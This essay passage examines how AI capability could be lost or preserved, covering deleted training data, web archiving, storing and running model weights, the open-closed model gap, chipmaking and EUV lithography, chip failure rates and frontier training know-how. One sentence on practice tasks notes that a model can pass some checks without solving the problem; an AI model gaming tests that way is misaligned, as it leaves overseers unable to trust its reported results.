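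OpenAI first said that it had deleted the datasets because it was no longer using them, then withdrew that explanation and said the reasons were confidential legal advice. The law gives companies conflicting incentives. ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out that the judge in a case against Anthropic had faulted it for keeping pirated books permanently, while a magistrate in the OpenAI case suggested that deleting them could be evidence of deliberate infringement. Stein later set aside the magistrate's order, which was about whether OpenAI had to reveal its legal advice. A company that wants to avoid both problems might keep fewer records of what it trained on, which would make its work harder to repeat.

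The deletion did little practical harm. OpenAI had already moved on to other data, and nobody needs those particular books to train a model as good as GPT-3. OpenAI nearly lost the ability to reproduce one old product exactly. It found the files only after a lawsuit gave it a strong reason to look, and a researcher who wanted to repeat the GPT-3 experiment would have had much less power to make OpenAI search.

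### Collecting the data again

If a dataset came from the web, a successor could try to collect it again, but the web keeps changing. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer available ten years later. Archives preserve some of the missing pages. The non-profit Common Crawl has been saving large samples of the web since 2008, and many developers start from its files.

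Fear of AI companies is making this kind of preservation harder. The Guardian, The New York Times and Reddit have limited or blocked the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, largely because they worry AI companies will take their content from it, according to Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). Its author, Mark Graham, runs the Wayback Machine and so has an interest in the dispute, but his concern is reasonable because a page that no archive may copy can vanish when its publisher closes.

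A publisher can license its archive to one AI company for a fixed number of years. If that company failed, a successor might get the files without the right to train on them.

The hardest data to replace may be the practice tasks that companies build for training by trial and error. A task might consist of a broken computer program, the tools to repair it and a hidden test that checks whether the repair worked. Companies rarely publish such tasks. The tasks can stop running for the same reasons as any other software, and they reflect many judgments about what counts as a good answer. A successor could hire experts to write new ones, but would have to find out again which tasks improve a model and which ones it can pass without solving the problem.

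### Storing and running the weights

Each weight is one parameter. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is among the largest, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. The user also needs a few small files that specify how the weights fit together and how to split text into the pieces the model expects.

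Running the model takes much more expensive equipment. The computer has to read a large share of the weights for every piece of text it produces, and a portable drive is far too slow for this, so the weights have to fit in fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes. A server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for the trillion-parameter model and leaves 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Kimi K3 would need at least 20 of these chips, which means three servers. Engineers can halve the memory needed by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy.

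An ordinary server with no AI chips could also run some large models slowly. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). A server with enough memory that reads from it at 500 gigabytes a second could produce at most nine tokens a second, or roughly seven words. That is fast enough for a conversation, but a reasoning model may write 50,000 tokens before it answers a hard question, which would take at least an hour and a half.

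Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card took a year or less to match the best models' performance. So even if most large servers disappeared, a good deal of AI ability could survive on home computers.

### Who keeps the closed models?

Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot delete it. A closed model survives only as long as its owner keeps the files. The owner may have several backups, but a bankruptcy or a decision by management could affect all of them at once. The owner also has a good reason to limit the number of copies, because any of them could be stolen.

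In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to reduce this risk by preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a small, low-cost step, which seems right given how little space the files need. Keeping old models available to users is much more expensive, because the cost grows with every model a company offers. Anthropic has done this for at least one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

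Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if the company failed. This would be sensible, since that is one of the more likely ways to lose them. The promise also covers only the weights and a report on each retired model, so Anthropic could keep it and still lose the data and code needed to train the model again.

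### How far behind the open models are

If every closed model disappeared, people would have to fall back on the best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much open models lag closed ones by taking an open model's score on a combined set of tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

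Other measurements give a larger gap. Barry's October 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identified GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity skills. An earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put slightly older open-weight models four to seven months behind.

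The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what users would lose.

All these figures may understate the gap with the best models, because companies may have stronger ones that they have not released. Even so, the public would lose months of progress rather than decades. Those months might be hard to make up, because progress in open models may depend partly on closed ones. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Companies can also stop publishing their weights. According to Epoch AI, Meta once argued strongly for open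 models but later planned to keep its next one closed, at least at first.

### What the weights leave out

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users have been campaigning to get it back ever since. In October, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights but keep its data, methods and internal tools private. He compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位.

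An expert with a model's weights and accompanying files can see how many layers the model has and how they connect. But the files don't show which data the developers used and in what order, how they filtered it, how quickly they adjusted the weights at each stage, or which earlier attempts failed. The model can repeat some passages from its training data, but nobody could recover the whole dataset that way. Most open-weight releases come with a technical report that describes part of the training process but doesn't include the data.

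A few projects publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with the training data, the code for each stage and copies of the weights saved during training. Someone who repeats the training can compare their model with the copy saved at the same point to find out roughly when something went wrong.

Even this recipe depends partly on other models. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, but that its developers relied partly on text that other models had written. The developers published that text, so anyone can reuse it. But producing more of it, or a better version for a larger model, would require those other models, whose own recipes may be secret.

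The *Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, describes in more than 200 pages how a team trained SmolLM3, a small model with three billion parameters. It includes what went wrong, which developers usually leave out. The team had already trained the model on a trillion pieces of text when they noticed that it was doing worse on tests than it should have been. Nothing had crashed, and the model's predictions had been improving steadily.

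The engineers eventually traced the problem to the random numbers used as starting weights. They had split each layer of the model across several chips, and each chip should have filled its share with different random numbers, but a mistake in the code made them all use the same ones. The mistake had not affected the team's previous model because that model was not split in this way. The team fixed the code and started again from the beginning.

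This resembles the Fogbank problem, where a reasonable process change exposed a requirement nobody had been checking. The Hugging Face team found its mistake much faster because it could run small experiments that changed one thing at a time. The team also wrote up the mistake, so other engineers now know to look for it.

Documented projects like these make it very unlikely that people will forget how to train a small or medium-sized language model. They do less to protect knowledge of how to train frontier models. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many. Some problems appear only when a model is very large or the training uses many thousands of chips, and the companies that have solved those problems have published much less about them.

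### Asking a model how to build a model

A model that can write training code is a store of know-how. It learned from papers, manuals, public programs and discussions between engineers, so it can explain GRPO, write code that implements it and suggest sensible settings. One portable drive can therefore preserve a great deal of explicit knowledge about AI, along with a model that can search it and answer questions.

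Unlike a library, a good model with access to a computer can also read an error message, inspect the code, try a change and see whether it helped. This is useful to people working from papers alone, who, like some of Collins's laser builders, often don't know what to ask. Such a model could have replaced the missing TensorFlow component for someone reviving GPT-2's old code, without being told which one was missing.

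Open-weight models can already do demanding technical work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Writing an attack is different from training a model, but both take many steps and require noticing mistakes along the way. The result is good evidence that a downloadable model can apply technical knowledge, not just recite it.

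Engineers can also pass on a model's abilities without knowing its recipe by training another model on its answers, which is usually called distillation. DeepSeek used it to transfer R1's reasoning to a series of smaller models that could already handle language. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Epoch AI reports that a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A surviving model could therefore help to train its replacements, though a much smaller replacement would lose a lot of the ability.

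There are limits to what anyone could recover this way. A model has little information about how its developers trained it unless they included their internal documents in its training data, and a company that wants to protect its secrets has good reason to leave them out. It also has no information about methods invented after its training ended, except what it can read or work out.

Experiments could fill some of these gaps, and a model can run small ones quickly. But a fault that appears only in the largest training runs may take weeks and millions of dollars to reproduce, even with a model's help. A surviving model could advise on how to restart chip production only if people still had enough working hardware to run it.

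## The making of AI chips

A model's weights are easy to copy, but the chips that run the model take months to make, in factories that cost billions of dollars and rely on a machine that only one company sells.

### From a design to a finished chip

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Designers lay them out with specialised software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. They send the finished design to a separate manufacturer, usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

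TSMC builds the chips in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with photoresist, a substance that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine then projects a shrunken image of the circuit pattern onto the resist. Chemicals wash away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film uncovered beneath it. The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, and the most critical ones have to line up to within a few nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre).

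Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The names no longer match the size of anything on the chip, but a lower number means smaller transistors, which do more work with the same amount of electricity.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly use light of 193 nm, and the best, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by putting water over the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but TrendForce (2025) notes that this tends to cause alignment errors and more defects.

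Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Each costs about $250 million and fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The mirrors that focus this light take months to make, and they come from a subsidiary of the German company Zeiss that works only with ASML. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML has 5,100 suppliers and that an EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. ASML also has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines.

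Etching and deposition equipment comes from more companies than lithography equipment does, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Newcomers have also had more success making it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), Chinese suppliers now provide over 40% of the etching and deposition equipment in China but only 18% of the lithography equipment.

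An AI chip also needs very fast memory made of stacked chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In the last major step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC aims to offer advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029.

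Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, but *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) puts Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity at over 90%.

### What a factory has to know

A company can buy the machines and still be unable to make the chips. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but factories did not use them for commercial production until 2019. In between, ASML's engineers and their customers had to get the machines to work reliably with real wafers. The head of EUV at TSMC described TSMC and ASML as "one team".

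Part of the skill is tracing a flaw in a wafer to its source, which might be the lithography machine or any of hundreds of other steps. Low and colleagues suggest that less experienced engineers may be unable to do this. TSMC's chief executive said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high output (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

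Much of this knowledge is in Taiwan, where about 87% of TSMC's at least 83,000 employees work. One of the company's executives says that anything it needs there is within an hour's reach. If Collins is right that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community, the engineers and suppliers around TSMC's plants are a good example of one.

### Moving a process to a new plant

Manufacturers judge a process by its yield, the share of chips that work. A speck of dust or a small error can ruin a chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly

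yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect for every ten square centimetres, about 90% of chips of one square centimetre would work, but only 45% of chips of eight square centimetres, which is about the size of a large AI processor. (Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged part.)

Intel once let engineers improve a process while installing it in a new plant, and then struggled to match the original plant's results. It replaced this practice with a rule called Copy Exactly. A new plant had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to details of the equipment and pipework, unless that was impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. Intel reported in 1998 that plants following the rule matched the original yields from the start. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five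 fab phases in year one* (2026) likens TSMC's current use of identical recipes and tools at several plants to Intel's method.

Copy Exactly guards against the mistake that spoiled Fogbank, because engineers copy a step even when they see no reason for it. But they need a working plant to copy and suppliers who still sell the same equipment.

TSMC decided in 1996 to build its first American plant, in Washington State. The company took four years to get operations there under control, and profit margins stayed 20 to 25% below those in Taiwan on the same products. TSMC later postponed full production at its Arizona project from 2024 to 2025, partly because it could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment.

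The chips turned out well. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American division said that Arizona's early yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable plants in Taiwan (Hawkins, 2024, *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push*). Patel and colleagues point out that this comparison favours Arizona. Taiwanese plants had already spent more than two years perfecting the process before it was transferred, and Arizona's early chips were mostly about one square centimetre, while a plant in Taiwan was making Nvidia processors of nearly eight. By the formula above, the difference in chip size could easily change the yield by more than four points.

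TSMC can evidently move a process across an ocean and get good results. Its Arizona plant was contributing to profits by July 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. But TSMC kept its original plants running throughout, and it brought in construction firms from Taiwan that had built its earlier factories. Most of its raw-material suppliers had not yet set up in Arizona.

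Small differences between TSMC's factories can matter. In Taiwan, TSMC runs its own gas supply, but in Arizona it hired the company Linde to run it. An outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the Arizona factory and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers.

### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. China is therefore trying to develop its own. This effort is the closest thing to a current test of whether a government with plenty of money, trained engineers and eager customers can reinvent the technology.

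Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype chipmaking machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. Reuters' unnamed sources said this would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' intimate knowledge of the technology. The recruits included ASML's former head of light source technology, and some worked under false names. Some signing bonuses reached 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

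The project is also trying to train new experts. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera films each desk, and graduates who succeed get a bonus. Filming should capture some of the handwork that drawings leave out, though it can't record why an experienced engineer chose one method over another. Secrecy probably slows the learning. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the work, isolates its teams from one another, so fewer people can learn from any one discovery.

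The Chinese prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters described it, and Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer. The main obstacle is precision optics like those Zeiss makes. The builders have used parts salvaged from old ASML machines and restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon.

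The light is also too weak. ASML's production machines generate about 600 watts and process roughly 220 wafers an hour. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a source that it says uses 90% Chinese components, but *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts its output at only 15 watts. If speed rose in proportion to power, 15 watts would be enough for five or six wafers an hour, even in an otherwise perfect machine. ASML has found a way to reach 1,000 watts, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source* (2026).

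The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial use only in the late 2030s, 12 to 14 years after the 2025 prototype, based on ASML's history. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years.

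These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a few working chips are much easier to make than thousands of wafers a day. The later dates look more believable for commercial production. But ASML's history is only one case, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. For instance, it already knows that tin droplets work, whereas ASML tried xenon first. AI may also speed up some of the research.

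China's work on the older DUV machines is another reason for caution. A state-owned company has begun making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, but ASML supplies around 130 in a typical year. The first Chinese machines will go to factories for testing. Late deliveries of Japanese components have held back output. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a Financial Times finding that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

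A determined government can reinvent a great deal, but it takes many years, even with experienced people and examples of the product. If ASML closed tomorrow, its successors would have a much easier task than China has, because they could openly hire ASML's staff, buy from Zeiss, and study hundreds of working machines. They would have few of these advantages if they waited forty years.

### The leading process and the rest of chipmaking

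The risk is very different for the newest chips and for older ones. In this table, "few practitioners" means that one company or a handful can do the work.

| | Few practitioners | Unrecorded process knowledge | Vanished demand | Single source | Secrecy | No outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Leading chips | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
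| Older chips | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |

EUV machines and leading chips meet most of the conditions for loss, but demand for them has not vanished, as it had before most of the modern losses. TSMC planned to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. A collapse in AI spending would hurt the company badly, since high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 66% of its revenue in the second quarter. But smartphones brought in another 22%, and phone makers bought most of the early chips made with EUV, before the AI boom. Phone makers would probably buy enough chips to keep the process in use, though with fewer plants and slower progress.

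A war or a major earthquake in Taiwan is a more serious threat, because it could destroy most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips and kill or scatter many of the people who run it. Some of the know-how would survive at Samsung, at Intel and in Arizona, where TSMC plans to invest $265 billion. TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory there on 4 December 2026, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the second is not due to make 3 nm chips in volume until the second half of 2027.

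The ability to make older chips is much less likely to be lost, because companies in Asia, Europe and North America make them. TSMC has added a plant for 28 nm and 16 nm chips in Japan and is building another in Germany. These plants also need ASML or its few rivals for spare parts. Chinese factories have been preparing for a ban on servicing by hiring outside engineers and using grey-market parts to repair older ASML machines. These repairs would presumably get harder as the supply of old machines ran down.

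### Training on older chips

Losing only the newest process would be a modest setback. TSMC expects its next process, A14, to use 25 to 30% less power than its current 2 nm process at the same speed, so staying with 2 nm would take 33 to 43% more electricity for the same work.

Going back several generations would take many more chips to reach the same speed. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s. The table gives rough estimates, based on Nvidia's published specifications, of how many other Nvidia chips would match their total speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

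| Chip | Year | Process | Trillion operations per second | Chips needed | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2024 | Improved 5 nm class | 2,250 | 44,000 | 44 MW |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 989 | 100,000 | 70 MW |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 312 | 317,000 | 127 MW |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 125 | 791,000 | 237 MW |

TSMC made the A100 without EUV. A world that lost every EUV machine but kept its DUV machines could therefore still match H100s by using about three times as many A100s and 1.8 times the electricity. Matching B200s would take about seven times as many A100s and nearly three times the electricity. The extra chips would also need more memory, packaging and network equipment, and the larger cluster would break down more often.

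However, less of the progress came from manufacturing than the table suggests. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, though it is made with nearly the same process, mainly because Nvidia joined two large pieces of silicon in one package. Engineers could use many of today's design ideas to make a better 7 nm chip than the A100.

Making chips below 7 nm with DUV is expensive. TrendForce reported second-hand estimates that 5 nm wafers from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with a yield as low as 33%. If TSMC's yield on the same chip were 80%, each working chip from SMIC could cost up to about 3.6 times as much.

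### How long the installed chips would last

If all production of AI chips stopped, people could keep using the ones they had. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives some idea of how fast those would fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and traced about 59% of them, roughly 250, to faults in the chips or their memory. That is a rate of about one fault a year for every ten chips.

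If every fault destroyed a chip, half would be left after six and a half years and 35% after ten. But operators can clear many faults by restarting or repairing the machine. If only a third of faults were permanent, about 70% of the chips would survive ten years. Neither estimate accounts for wear, because Meta's chips were fairly new and 54 days is too short to observe it. Owners could slow the decline by running the chips cooler and keeping some switched off as spares.

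Companies were already building sites with 100,000 AI chips in 2024. Even at the higher failure rate, such a site would have about 35,000 working chips after ten years, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3. If they were H200s (H100s with more memory), they could instead run over 1,400 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, each serving many users at once. People would therefore have years to use existing models and train new ones of moderate size, as long as they could still get power supplies, cooling equipment and the ordinary chips that control them.

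They would also have time to rebuild, but perhaps not enough. TSMC needs five to seven years for a new process, and at the higher failure rate about half the chips would still work after that long. But TSMC starts with experienced staff and working suppliers. Patel and colleagues think restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades, and only 12% of the chips would still work after twenty years at that failure rate.

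## The people who train frontier models

Even if enough chips survived, someone would still have to know how to train a model on them. In the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall warns that most of the decisions that matter never appear in the final paper. But a few developers now publish their logs and mistakes, so outsiders can see part of what a training team knows.

### When the loss jumps

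Training teams watch the loss more closely than any other number. It measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss should fall smoothly for weeks, but sometimes it suddenly jumps. Most of these spikes pass within a few steps, but others ruin the model, and engineers have to decide which kind they have. To recover, they usually return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in the run, and try again.

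*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, records such trouble in unusual detail. The university's largest model has about 375 billion parameters. A program checked the loss every half hour and restarted the run from a recent checkpoint if the loss stayed too high. The team had to go back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, about 1% of the run.

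In one episode, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The program went back to step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that got far enough spiked again in almost the same place. A rollback to step 196,000 got past that point, but new spikes appeared a little further on. The program then restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem. The team had deliberately set no limit on restarts. It treated repeated failures at one step as a sign that an engineer should look at the checkpoint and decide how far to go back.

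Engineers sometimes fix a problem without fully understanding the fix. While training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek found that rollbacks did not stop the spikes from coming back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two techniques that did. The model contains many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them to handle each piece of text. One technique makes that choice using a slightly older copy of the weights, and the other caps extreme values inside the model. DeepSeek cannot fully explain why they work, much as Rocketdyne could not for its baffles, but DeepSeek published both techniques, so other engineers can copy them.

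Practitioners can also be wrong about what works. Engineers often respond to a loss spike by skipping the batch of text that seemed to cause it, a practice that Wan, Liu and colleagues mention in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping such batches only postponed the next failure by a few steps.

Experience can also mislead. When a group that began at Stanford University planned Marin 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, it considered including QK-Norm, a component that keeps certain numbers inside the model from growing too large. The group left it out because a smaller model and a trial run of a larger one had both been stable without it. Spikes appeared early in training, and the group asked other practitioners about them. According to Marin's retrospective, some replied that the run was doomed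 and others that the spikes looked acceptable. The group tried limiting the size of each adjustment to the weights, skipping suspicious steps and changing the method of adjustment, but nothing worked for long. It finally added QK-Norm, and the spikes disappeared.

Some teams now have much less trouble. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single spike in an entire training run and credits close monitoring. That is encouraging, though teams have more reason to publish results from runs that go smoothly.

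### Which small experiments to trust

Full training runs cost too much for teams to try every option, so they test ideas on small models and judge which results will hold for a large one.

Much of this testing concerns the mixture of training data. According to Hugging Face's playbook, scientific papers seem like ideal training text but can make small models worse. The Hugging Face team also tried making computer code a quarter of the training text, as recommended in one published study, but its model did worse on several English tests, so the team settled on 10%. In earlier projects, it had tried automatic methods for choosing the mixture, but these mostly recommended using more of whatever the team already had most of, so it went back to adjusting the mixture by hand.

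Even a careful experiment can leave a lot to judgment. The K2-Horizon team used three small models to test whether to halve the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. Halving it reduced the training loss by about 3 to 5%. On text the models had not seen, two of them improved by about 1% or less and the third got very slightly worse. The team halved the batch size for its largest model anyway. This may well have been right, but checking would mean training that model a second time, which nobody is going to do.

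Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* reports that the Allen Institute for AI evaluated about 1,000 versions while developing Tülu 3, its 2024 recipe for the later stages of training. At least 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. The project had more than 20 authors, but two to four engineers could apply the finished method. A written recipe can therefore preserve the ability to repeat a result with far fewer people than are needed to develop the next one.

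### Keeping thousands of chips working

Hardware failures have interrupted large training runs for years. Meta's *OPT* (2022) reported at least 35 manual restarts in two months on 992 chips, and the company had to take more than 100 machines out of service. Figures in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) imply about one interruption every three hours for Meta's much larger Llama 3 run.

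A chip that keeps running but produces wrong results is harder to deal with than one that stops working. Engineers call this problem silent data corruption, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an earlier Google estimate that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training. One wrong result can spread to every machine in the run. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, once needed more than eight hours of tests to find the faulty machines.

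ByteDance has since automated much of this work. Over three months, its system identified 38,236 failures that came with a clear error message and 5,948 that did not. When the system can't quickly find the faulty machine, it removes a group of suspect machines, brings in spares and carries on. With this approach, a job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of three months doing useful work. As with the machine that replaced "golden hands" in copying DNA, a company now needs fewer people who can diagnose a fault by instinct, though its engineers may never learn what was wrong.

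Some of the skill is also now taught in ordinary technical courses. Foreman's course for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026), covered preparing data, saving checkpoints and restarting automatically after a failure.

It is less clear whether such courses can prepare anyone for the largest runs. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relays an unnamed practitioner's view that each increase in scale will bring new faults. He also repeats a story that OpenAI's original GPT-4 run went wrong because the software added many small numbers to a large total in a number format too imprecise to register them. The story is hearsay, but the practitioner's general view is plausible.

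### How many people can do it?

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, which a venture capitalist wrote in early 2025, is the source of a popular estimate that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. An "accomplished AI technologist" had once told the author this, and the author added that the number had grown since then. The figure was a remark rather than a count, and it is unclear whether it included only people who could lead the work or everyone who could do an essential part of it.

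Companies behave as if such people are scarce. The same article put the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, reported that Google had just lost two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Thinking Machines, a well-funded newcomer, had lost four of its co-founders within a year.

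But high pay is weak evidence that only a few people can train a good model. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing will pay a great deal for slightly better judgment about how to use it, even if hundreds of other people could do the job adequately.

People also spread know-how when they change jobs, just as visits and staff exchanges spread knowledge of how to build the TEA laser. Epoch AI lists two other routes: gossip between researchers and reconstructing rivals' methods from public information. A company that loses a whole team may struggle for a while, because its projects depend on people who are used to working together, but the field loses very little if they all go to competitors.

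DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, both founded in 2023, had models that could compete with the leaders' by early 2025. Very small teams can train models below the frontier. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one researcher kept the model's training run going all summer while mostly working on other things. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough computing power could now do the main training for a model like Llama 3.

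Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the most important factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese models have nevertheless stayed only months behind the best models, which would be surprising if their makers lacked some essential secret.

These examples are good evidence that know-how spreads fast while the field is thriving, but weaker evidence of how quickly people could recover it after a long break. The newcomers could hire experienced staff, read recent papers and study their rivals' products. Marin's lone researcher used software and chips that other people had already made reliable.

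Nobody publishes a count of practitioners, but team sizes allow a rough estimate. The paper on ByteDance's system for handling failures has 35 authors, and the Tülu 3 paper has more than 20. A developer that needs 20 to 40 people for each of five jobs (data, the main training run, later training, computing systems and testing) would employ 100 to 200 practitioners. If about 15 organisations can train a model that is no more than roughly a year behind the best, that makes 1,500 to 3,000 people worldwide. If 20 people at each organisation could direct a whole training run, about 300 people worldwide could do so.

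These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Author lists include people who contributed little, the largest companies probably employ more than 200 practitioners, and the number of organisations is a matter of judgment. Still, "maybe 100" looks plausible as the number of people who could lead a frontier training run a few years ago, but much too low for everyone with an essential skill today.

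### When AI does the work

Models now do a growing share of this work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

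People may lose the skill because they no longer practise it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's experts use AI well because they learned their trade without it. Companies now give AI the routine work that used to train beginners. The article cites a study of American payrolls, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to other workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

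Those figures cover many occupations and are weak evidence about AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so these companies evidently still want beginners. But well-paid beginners can still get less practice. Someone who approves Claude's repair of a training run has not had to find the fault, and may be less able to find the next one alone. *Borrowed expertise* acknowledges that AI could also teach beginners, but its author, a university professor, sees students asking for answers rather than hints.

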